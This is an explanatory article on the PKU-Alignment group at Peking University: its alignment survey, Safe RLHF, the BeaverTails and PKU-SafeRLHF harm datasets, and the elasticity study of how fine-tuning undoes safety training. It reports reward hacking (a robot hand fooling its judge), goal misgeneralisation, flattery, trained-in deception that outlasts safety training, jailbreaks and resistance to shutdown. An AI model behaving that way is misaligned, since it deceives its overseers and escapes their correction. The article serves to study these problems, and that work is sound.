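# The PKU-Alignment group at Peking University

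## The group, the basics of its field, and its survey of AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend and respect what people value. PKU-Alignment is a research group at Peking University that studies this problem, mainly in large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Yang Yaodong leads the group as part of his PKU Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR Lab) at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The group became known in 2023 for a training method, Safe RLHF, and a long survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023) by Ji, Qiu and colleagues.

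### People and origins

Before working on alignment, Yang specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. By December 2023, he was an assistant professor at Peking University and head of the PAIR Lab, according to SCAI's *Yaodong Yang* (2023), a biography published that month for the Singapore Conference on AI. It also lists a doctorate from University College London and earlier jobs as a lecturer at King's College London and a machine learning manager at the insurer American International Group. Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a profile from his 2024–2025 fellowship there, adds that he was a principal researcher at Huawei UK. Neither biography dates these earlier jobs.

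Students wrote much of the group's best-known work. Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu, Boyuan Chen and Borong Zhang share first authorship of the survey, which has 24 authors. Juntao Dai, who also publishes as Josef Dai, co-wrote the survey and led the Safe RLHF paper. Chen joined the group as an undergraduate. Chen's web page, *Undergraduate Research Overview*, lists work on the PKU-SafeRLHF data and on Aligner, a small model that corrects a larger model's answers.

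The group began with safe reinforcement learning, in which a program has to maximise its reward while keeping a second quantity, usually called cost, under a limit. For example, a simulated robot might have to reach a goal quickly without hitting things. The group's OmniSafe is a software toolkit for this kind of learning, and its Safety-Gymnasium, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, is a set of test environments. In the same year the group applied the idea to language models in Safe RLHF, with harmful answers in place of collisions. In July 2026 the group's GitHub page showed 25 code repositories. Safe RLHF had about 1,600 stars, which work much like bookmarks, OmniSafe had about 1,100 and Safety-Gymnasium had 571.

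More recent projects deal with systems that see and act. A third-party copy of the group's website, PKU-Alignment Group, lists four papers at NeurIPS 2025. One, SafeVLA, puts safety limits on models that control robots. Another, Safe RLHF-V, extends the 2023 method to models that take in images. Yang also co-wrote SafeMCP, according to *Yaodong Yang*, his page in the ACL Anthology, a database of language-processing papers. SafeMCP predicts the risk of giving an AI agent a new tool and can block access to it.

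### Pre-training, fine-tuning and RLHF

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable weights. In pre-training, developers have it predict the next word over an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but that doesn't make it useful. Given a question, for example, it may produce more questions in the same style. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want.

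Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to train a model. Ji and colleagues describe three usual stages. Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on good examples of following instructions. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, annotators choose the answer they prefer in each pair, and the developers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers with high scores. Using comparisons makes sense because people are better at judging behaviour than at demonstrating it or setting rewards by hand.

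A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects choices with scores. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. During training the reward model pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that the annotator chose. In the example the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores further.

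The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged, so a reward model can rank answers without marking any point on its scale as safe, a gap that the group later filled in Safe RLHF. Comparisons also don't show how much better one option is. Ji and colleagues repeat an example from Stephen Casper and colleagues, in which one action is always worth 1, while another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. The second is worth 4 on average, but the first wins 60% of the comparisons, so a system that learns from comparisons will favour the first action.

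The reward model used in the last stage only approximates what people want, so a model trained hard enough to raise its score will find answers that score well but serve people badly. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the natural logarithm of how many times as likely an answer has become. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. Some developers also mix in pre-training text at this stage to preserve the model's general abilities.

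RLHF remains common but is no longer the only method. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call it a default ingredient in many language-model pipelines. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, point to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that learned to reason from rewards produced by fixed rules. The fourth version of the group's survey, dated February 2024, predates such models and treats human comparisons as the main method.

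### Why alignment, and how it fails

The survey's case for alignment is that deep-learning systems have a growing influence on society and bring serious risks, that misalignment is a significant source of those risks, and that alignment research can reduce them.

For the second step, Ji and colleagues rely partly on existing models, which give untruthful answers and flatter their users, and larger models sometimes do so more. The rest of the evidence concerns the future. Misalignment would lead to catastrophe only if people build superintelligent systems, these systems pursue large-scale goals, the goals conflict with human ones, and humans lose control as a result. Doubt about any one of these conditions weakens the conclusion. Ji and colleagues also cite a poll in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, but they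 caution that such answers may depend on how the question is worded.

The third step has the least support. The survey covers many methods, but few had been tested on a system more capable than its supervisors. It acknowledges that standard safety training had failed to remove certain deceptive behaviours that experimenters had deliberately trained into models.

Most failures, in their account, are cases of reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, because the score leaves out something that matters. In goal misgeneralisation, the score may be correct, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward in training. It then pursues that goal competently when circumstances change.

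The standard example of the second failure is CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave a program 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end. The program learned to avoid enemies and obstacles and reach the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

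More varied training made the program pursue the coin far more reliably, even when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with a similar result. After training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, the program could find them anywhere.

Raw success rates can mislead here. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right still picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline program did so in 55.50%. Many of the coins evidently lay along the route, and the small gap may only mean that the first program was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

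Ji and colleagues concede that the distinction between reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation "can be vague at times". One of their examples of goal misgeneralisation is a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, so that the human judge thought it had succeeded. The trick earned approval during training, which makes it reward hacking by their own definition. The distinction matters in practice because the remedy for a faulty score is a better score, while a failure like the one in CoinRun requires more varied training.

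### Four aims: the RICE framework

The survey answers these failures with four aims, which it abbreviates to RICE.

| Aim | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system works reliably in varied situations and under attack, and keeps the right objective | A chatbot refuses a harmful request even when the user hides it in a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to defeat safety training |
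| Interpretability | People can understand the system's decisions and its inner reasoning | Researchers examine the network itself to find out whether a model that passes its tests does so honestly |
| Controllability | People can direct the system and intervene | The system does not resist when its operators shut it down or change its objective |
| Ethicality | The system respects society's norms and values | The system does not treat one social group worse than another |

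Ji and colleagues describe these as intermediate objectives that serve alignment. They consider an older standard, "helpful, honest and harmless", too narrow because it omits controllability and robustness.

The four RICE aims overlap. The survey matches each research method with the aims it serves, and most methods serve several. It lists RLHF as a main route to both controllability and ethicality, and all five governance entries as main routes to all four aims. The main reasons the survey gives for interpretability are that it lets people assess a system's safety and supervise it, which makes it largely a means to the other three. A system's robustness covers "the correctness of its objective", and a system with the correct objective under all conditions would already have most of what the word alignment implies. RICE therefore works better as a checklist of things to look for than as a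 division of alignment into separate parts.

The aims can also conflict. A fully controllable system would obey a harmful order that an ethical system would refuse. The survey touches on this conflict in its discussion of malicious use, noting that a system can be aligned with an ill-intentioned user and still threaten everyone else. But it lists the four aims "in no particular order", leaving open which should give way, and its definition of controllability does not specify whose control counts. Robustness and controllability may also conflict, because training that makes an objective hard for attackers to change could make it hard for the developer to correct.

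*Position* (2026), a paper on AI safety and control, goes further and separates controllability from alignment altogether. On this view, alignment shapes what a system does by default, whereas controllability concerns whether the system stays under explicit authority when that default is unsafe or contested. The disagreement is partly about words, since Ji and colleagues deliberately chose a broad definition of alignment, but it is also substantive. If controllability is one of four aims, good results on the other three might seem to make up for weak control. They cannot do so if controllability is a separate safeguard, because it has to work precisely when the rest has failed. For AI agents that act over long periods with little supervision, treating controllability as a separate safeguard seems safer.

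Other researchers have taken up the framework, mostly as a list of criteria. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the four aims in a study of alignment that draws on principal-agent economics. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) state that their proposed design satisfies all four, but the claim is not based on measurements, and the paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. Peking University's own publicity is a weaker guide to the framework's influence. Its *LLM Safety Alignment Center* lists RICE among the achievements of Yang's team, along with the "helpful, honest, harmless" standard, which the survey itself credits to Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021.

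### Forward and backward alignment

RICE describes what an aligned system should be like. The survey divides the work of aligning a system into two parts that form a cycle. Forward alignment trains a system to meet a set of requirements. Backward alignment checks the system in practice, governs its use and revises the requirements for the next round of training.

Forward alignment has two parts, learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. The first covers RLHF and related methods. Its hardest problem is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work they can no longer judge. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, on the theory that evaluating an argument is easier than producing one. The second part deals with systems that behave well in training and then face unfamiliar situations, as in CoinRun. Sometimes the system itself causes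 the shift. A recommendation algorithm, for example, may alter the tastes of the users whose clicks it learns from.

Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence about a system through safety tests, deliberate attacks ("red teaming") and interpretability tools. Governance covers government regulation, companies' internal rules and outside audits. The survey includes it because no set of tests can anticipate everything that happens in the real world.

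This scheme was meant to improve on an older distinction between outer alignment (whether designers specify the right goal) and inner alignment (whether the trained system actually pursues it). Critics had complained that people understood those terms differently. The new terms have also been used in different ways. In the survey, backward alignment takes place before, during and after training, so the terms distinguish kinds of work, not periods of time. Rodemann and colleagues adopt the terms but define backward alignment as changing a trained model's weights during or after deployment. They add that the separation is "often less strict" in practice, for instance when a system keeps learning while in use. Dung and Mai count interpretability-based interventions as forward methods, because researchers can use what they find inside a network to change its behaviour. The survey places interpretability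 under backward alignment, although according to a footnote the same tools can help in training.

Malomgré and Simoens make the more substantial criticism that backward alignment, as it stands, only inspects models. They argue that when an audit finds a fault, developers have to retrain the model to fix it, because the safety behaviour is so entangled with the rest of the weights. They propose keeping the reward model as a separate object that people can audit and patch directly. Their criticism is a little unfair, since the survey does provide for correction through revised requirements in the next cycle, but the survey says little about the resources each round of correction requires.

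The cycle's safeguards could also fail together. According to the survey, different research directions should complement each other. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same conditions. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven possible causes of failure and tentatively concluded that many of the causes are common to several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out safety evaluations and governance, so it cannot show that the whole cycle would fail at once, but it suggests that the number of methods in a survey is a poor measure of safety.

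The idea that alignment is a repeated process has held up better than the exact division between its two halves. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature on value alignment, also defines it as an ongoing process between people and machines.

Specialists received the survey well as a work of reference. Its authors announced it on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *AI Alignment* and asked readers to report missing references and mistakes. One commenter called it "pretty good" and "a grab bag", and particularly praised the pages on scalable oversight. In July 2024, four of its authors followed it with an overview in Chinese, *对齐的理论、技术与评估 (Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024).

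Ji and colleagues themselves warned that frameworks in this field "can become outdated after merely a few years". The survey's descriptions of actual systems have aged most, and its definitions least. The February 2024 version of the survey names Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna as the best-known open models, and reports a prevailing view that releasing such models posed no significant risk at the time. That judgement was about the models of 2023 and does not carry over to stronger ones. The February 2024 version also treats AI systems that browse websites and act in the real world largely as a prospect, whereas Yang and his co-authors now design defences, such as SafeMCP, for agents that already pick up tools as they work.

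## Safe RLHF and the BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF data

In standard RLHF, annotators make a single choice between answers, which mixes judgements of helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, for example, a full recipe is more helpful but a refusal is safer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, trained a separate model to predict each judgement, and then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit.

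### The data

The labelling method comes from a companion project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It started with questions from earlier collections, including one by the AI company Anthropic, that people had written to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot. For the first release, the group generated several answers to each question with Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. About 70 annotators then worked in two stages.

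In the first stage, an annotator checks a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation, self-harm and controversial politics. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Because annotators judge the pair as a whole, a pair with a malicious question can still count as safe if the answer removes the risk.

In the second stage, annotators rank the answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They ignore harm when ranking helpfulness, so a clear drug recipe can rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every unsafe one.

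The full release has 333,963 labelled pairs from 16,851 prompts. Only 99,734 of the pairs are unique, because more than three annotators on average labelled each one. The release also has 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on safety labels, but only 62.39% on helpfulness rankings and 60.91% on harmlessness rankings. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the rankings are very noisy. Ji and colleagues also concede in the BeaverTails paper that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. People elsewhere might judge safety differently.

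An audit of Anthropic's data shows why a safety label is useful despite the noise. Anthropic had asked annotators only which of two answers was more harmful. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the conversations chosen as less harmful and found that 43.7% were still harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a usable reply. A separate safety label identifies the harmful replies but does little about the unusable ones. An automatic classifier rated 19% of the harmless BeaverTails conversations as unhelpful, though it was only 79% accurate on that class.

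The audit also describes BeaverTails as 55% harmless and 45% harmful. It appears to have swapped the shares, since the dataset paper lists 44.64% of pairs as safe and 55.36% as unsafe.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced a successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They revised the list of harms, adding cybercrime, copyright and national security among others, and defined three levels of severity. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm calls for the authorities or professionals, and severe harm calls for national or international resources. For drugs, a minor case is one person with a very small amount, a moderate case is organised street dealing, and a severe case is an international smuggling network.

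| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | about 44,600 |
| Question-answer pairs with safety labels | 333,963 (99,734 unique) | about 265,000 |
| Comparisons of two answers | 361,903 | about 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | none | 3 |
| Annotation | about 70 people | 28 people, with AI assistance |

Language models wrote 77.6% of the new prompts, following examples and guidelines from the researchers. In the PKU-SafeRLHF paper, Ji and colleagues credit the AI assistance with making the labels more consistent. However, consistent labels are not necessarily accurate, since annotators who see the same AI suggestion may also make the same mistake. A filter trained on the data identified the correct severity level in 85% of cases, but it recognised only 64% of severe cases as severe.

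### The reward model and the cost model

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the standard way. The cost model also needs a meaningful zero, because a limit on harm requires a number that separates safe from unsafe.

Dai and colleagues created that border by imagining an answer that lies exactly on it and has a cost of zero. Each safety label then becomes one more comparison: an unsafe answer is more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe answer is less harmful. For an answer with cost C, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

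P(more harmful than the borderline answer) = σ(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A cost of 2 means an 88% probability that the answer is unsafe, and a cost of −2 means 12%. If the cost model gives an answer a cost of 2 and the annotators labelled it unsafe, the training penalty is 0.13. If they labelled it safe, the penalty is 2.13, and training pushes the cost down.

For each pair of answers, the full penalty has one term for the ranking and one for each label:

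penalty = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here answer 1 is the more harmful of the two, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The ranking term orders the answers by harmfulness, and the label terms set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

In the first round of the experiment, the cost model put 95.62% of test answers on the correct side of zero. A later version, trained and tested on data from all three rounds, did so for 85.83% of answers and ranked pairs of answers correctly 70.44% of the time.

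The rankings still seem to add something that the labels lack. In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. They asked GPT-4 to compare the trained chatbots with the original Alpaca-7B. The chatbot trained with the cost model won 82.57% of the comparisons on harmlessness, while the better of two classifier versions won 64.50%.

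### A limit on average harm

Ideally, the chatbot would maximise its reward and never give an answer with a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce a condition on every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues settled for a condition on the average:

maximise the average reward R, provided that the average cost C ≤ limit

The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. To enforce it, they used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how heavily harm counts. Leaving aside the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training favours answers with a high value of

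(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

Suppose a risky answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. When λ is 0.25, the risky answer scores 2 and the cautious one 1.2, so training favours the risky answer. When λ is 1, the scores are 0.5 and 1.5, so training favours the cautious one. The two scores are equal when λ is 0.5.

Training alternates between adjusting the chatbot and adjusting λ. The rule for λ is

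ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

where ln is the natural logarithm and α sets the size of the steps. In the first round λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and the limit was 0. If the average cost of recent answers is 2, ln λ rises from 0 to 0.02 and λ becomes 1.02. If the average stayed at 2, λ would double after about 25 updates. An average cost of −2 would instead lower λ from 1 to 0.98, leaving more room for helpfulness. The logarithm keeps λ above zero, so harm never counts in a chatbot's favour.

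### The 2023 experiment

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B and ran the whole process three times, from collecting and labelling answers to training the chatbot. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest version with handwritten prompts and added some that worked to the data. They named the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, against 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The researchers also had human judges and GPT-4 compare the models' answers in pairs, and converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. In the human comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 237.98 points higher on harmlessness. In GPT-4's comparisons, the differences were 244.91 and 268.31. On the usual Elo scale, human judges would be expected to prefer Beaver-v3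 in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

The group assembled the evaluation prompts itself, writing some for the 14 harm categories, taking others from public datasets and setting aside a tenth of the prompts from its own attacks. The test therefore closely resembled the training, and other tests have given worse results. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a Safe RLHF model that the group had released. They used other researchers' prompts and 100 from the group's data. GPT-4 judged 51.16% of the model's answers safe, up from 23.74% for Alpaca-7B. The prompts and the judge differ from those of 2023, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Both show a large improvement, but the 2024 test found far more unsafe answers than the 2.45% in the group's own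 test.

To test whether adjusting λ during training helped, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on harm (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). The lowest and highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations. In principle, though, a fixed weight equal to the value at which λ settles should give much the same balance. The practical advantage of Safe RLHF is probably that it finds a suitable weight in a single training run.

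The evidence that annotators agree more when they rank helpfulness and safety separately is mixed. In the Safe RLHF experiment, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when giving one overall preference. In the full BeaverTails release, agreement on the separate rankings was about 61% to 62%, no better than for that single preference. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the annotators ranked different answers in the two cases.

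PKU-SafeRLHF offers a better test because annotators gave both kinds of judgement on the same answers. Ji and colleagues used each kind to train three generations of Alpaca and compared each trained model with its starting point. On the second generation, separate judgements led to a 94.0% win rate on harmlessness, against 88.6% for the single preference. On the first generation, the gap was only 0.4 percentage points. Separate judgements also led to higher helpfulness for all three generations. But the researchers used Safe RLHF with the separate judgements and ordinary RLHF with the single preference, so the gains can't be credited to the labels alone.

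### Can an average guarantee safety?

The most serious weakness of Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost of answers, so harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. Suppose a chatbot gives nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10. The average is −0.8, which passes the first-round limit of 0, although one answer in ten is very harmful. The stricter limit of −3 would rule out this case but still allow nine answers at −5 and one at +10, which average −3.5.

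Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and found it in the group's released model. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the model's average cost was −12.50, but 9.42% of its answers still had a cost above zero.

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization, replaces every negative cost with zero before taking the average, so only harmful answers count. In the example, the nine safe answers can no longer offset the bad one, and the average becomes +1. The model is trained only for helpfulness on safe answers, while unsafe answers also incur a penalty. The penalty's weight never falls during training, but it has an upper limit.

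Starting from Alpaca-7B, this method produced 96.08% safe answers according to the cost model, compared with 90.58% for the Safe RLHF model. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the figures were 72.03% and 51.16%. The method also did better than Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2-3B, a newer small model. Penalising each harmful answer clearly helps but doesn't guarantee safety, since GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of the method's answers unsafe.

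*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses another problem, that a model may meet the limit on its training prompts by luck. The method trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, then tests it on held-out prompts. It uses the test results to calculate an upper bound on the true average cost and releases the model only if that bound is zero or less. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

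With the ten answers above and a 5% risk of error, the upper bound is about +1.4, so the model fails. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the bound drops to about −0.6 and the model passes, even though 100 of its answers are very harmful. The method protects strongly against a misleadingly small sample, but it doesn't stop harmless answers from offsetting very harmful ones.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty weight keeps the excess as small as desired. If rewards stay between −10 and 10, a weight of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. In practice they use a moderate weight, which loosens the guarantee. They state that their method enforces safety on average, not for each answer, because limiting the worst possible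 answer would make training brittle.

The variant does reduce compensation in another way. Its cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so an extremely safe answer can't get a large negative cost that offsets a harmful one.

### Errors in the cost model

All these methods depend on a model's estimate of harm, so the accuracy of that estimate limits how safe a chatbot can be. Pandit and colleagues argue that the group's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this harmless reply as unsafe.

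They partly blame the rankings. A set of five answers yields ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. But the formula that Dai and colleagues published includes two label terms for every comparison, so the labels are not outnumbered. The lock-picking error is still real, but it may have more to do with the training examples than with the formula.

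Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on safety labels alone and report about 92% agreement with human judgements. Classifiers in the BeaverTails experiment did much worse than a model that also learned from rankings, but the two results are compatible because the newer classifier used different data and a different starting model. Human evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot in about 60% of comparisons, a moderate advantage that reflects both the new penalty and the new cost model.

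### Misuse of the published data

The group made its data public so that others could check and extend the work. More than half of the labelled pairs in BeaverTails are unsafe, and the rankings show which answers are most harmful. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse the objective and train a model to cause harm. Both dataset papers contain similar warnings.

They condemn such use and release the two datasets under a licence that forbids commercial use. Neither measure would stop a determined attacker. The answers in the datasets are probably a minor danger, because small and now outdated models wrote them. The labels are more useful to an attacker because they provide a ready-made training signal that could also work on a stronger model, and later fine-tuning can weaken safety training. But the open data also allowed Peng and colleagues to measure the flaw in averaging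 and test a remedy.

### From text to images and robots

The 2023 experiment covered only single exchanges in text. Safe RLHF-V, the group's version for images, also separates reward from cost, but its labels have to cover the image, question and answer together, because a question that looks harmless can become dangerous when it refers to a particular picture.

The group returned to the kind of problem it began with in SafeVLA, its work on robots. Safe RLHF assigns a cost to a chatbot's answer only once, at the end, but a robot can do damage at any point in a task, so SafeVLA has to add up costs over many actions.

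## Whether safety training lasts: the elasticity study and Aligner

Safe RLHF made a chatbot safer by adjusting its weights, but further fine-tuning can reverse the change. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning on a little harmful data could undo safety training and that even harmless data could weaken it. To explain this, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a fine-tuned model tends to return to what it learned in pre-training because the pre-training dataset is so much larger. They call this tendency elasticity. The published version (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) won a Best Paper award in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

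Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when developers try to align it. Rebound is an aligned model's quick return towards that behaviour when it is later trained against its alignment. Rebound is supposed to be faster the more alignment training the model has had.

### Prediction as compression

The argument starts from a link between predicting text and compressing it. A compression program can use a model's predictions to give likely words short codes and unlikely words long ones. With an ideal code, a word that the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The sum over a text is the length of the compressed file. Apart from the choice of unit, this sum is also the loss that pre-training minimises, so a model that predicts a dataset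 better compresses it into fewer bits.

Ji and colleagues then replace the network with a simpler representation, a tree of texts written as strings of zeros and ones, with a probability on each branch. A model of limited size captures the tree only down to a certain depth. Training on several datasets merges their trees, weighting each by the size of its dataset.

The theorem concerns three datasets: a huge one for pre-training (D₁), a much smaller one for alignment (D₂), and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning (D₃). As D₃ grows, the model's fit to the two earlier datasets changes in this ratio:

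(change in fit to D₂) / (change in fit to D₁) ≈ constant × (size of D₁ / size of D₂)

If the pre-training data outnumber the alignment data a thousand to one and the constant is 1, a little further training that adds 0.1 bits per symbol to the code for the alignment data adds only 0.0001 bits per symbol for the pre-training data. The merged tree consists almost entirely of pre-training text, so it already fits that text nearly as well as it can, and a slight shift hardly changes the fit. It fits the alignment data less closely, so the same shift affects them much more.

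Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness, so a spring a thousand times as stiff stretches a thousandth as far. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in fit to stretching. The comparison is imperfect because a stretched spring returns by itself when released, while a model changes only if someone trains it again.

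### Weak points in the theorem

The proof assumes that the probabilities in all three trees follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large and most are small. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. They also assume that the three distributions have identical parameters, which seems doubtful, since a collection of polite refusals is far more repetitive than text from the web. And they treat the datasets as unrelated, although harmful fine-tuning data often contains the same kinds of questions as the safety data, but with opposite answers.

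The merged tree also ignores the order of training. In practice, the latest data influence a model out of proportion to their size, which is why a few thousand examples can change a model trained on trillions of words.

The published version of the theorem also has a sign problem. Its measure of fit subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so a higher value means better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret a rise as a worse fit. Taken literally, the theorem implies that further training improves the fit to both earlier datasets. The size of the ratio doesn't depend on the sign, but the claim that safety gets worse does, so the evidence for that claim has to come from the experiments.

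### The resistance experiment

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on a single pass through a dataset and saved a copy after each third of the data. They had each copy answer a set of new questions. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones ("forward") and later copies on the answers of earlier ones ("inverse"), and compared the training losses. A lower loss would mean the model moved more easily in that direction.

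They did this with three models (Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B), three datasets and three pairs of copies. Going back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.1589 going back from the second copy to the first and 0.2018 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama2-13B on safe answers from BeaverTails, and 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. They don't report how much the losses vary between runs, so gaps this small mean little individually. The agreement across all 27 comparisons is harder to attribute to chance, even though they share models and data.

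The pattern may not be evidence of resistance, because a model's loss depends partly on how far it is from producing the answers and partly on how predictable the answers are. The two directions use different answers, and if the earlier copies wrote simpler or more repetitive ones, going back would give a lower loss even without any resistance. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also moves models only between stages of fine-tuning and never returns one to its pre-trained state.

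### The rebound experiment

The rebound experiment is more convincing because it measures behaviour. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. In one task, the positive examples were safe answers from BeaverTails and the negative ones were unsafe answers. The group's cost model scored the results. In the other task, the models continued film reviews in a favourable or unfavourable tone.

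Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster with a little contrary training and ended up lower than the others'. A higher starting score leaves more room to fall, but that alone wouldn't make a model finish lower. The decline slowed after the first sharp drop, which Ji and colleagues attribute to resistance near the pre-trained state, though a score also levels off when it has little further to fall.

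They repeated the test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The larger models dropped faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same happened with later versions of TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released copies after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-training. Tests on copies from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same pattern. The effect also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only on the film reviews, so this doesn't establish how well safety training lasts at that size.

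These trends could also arise because larger and longer-trained models learn faster from any examples, harmful or not. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, the larger models again changed more quickly, which both explanations predict.

### Later tests and rival explanations

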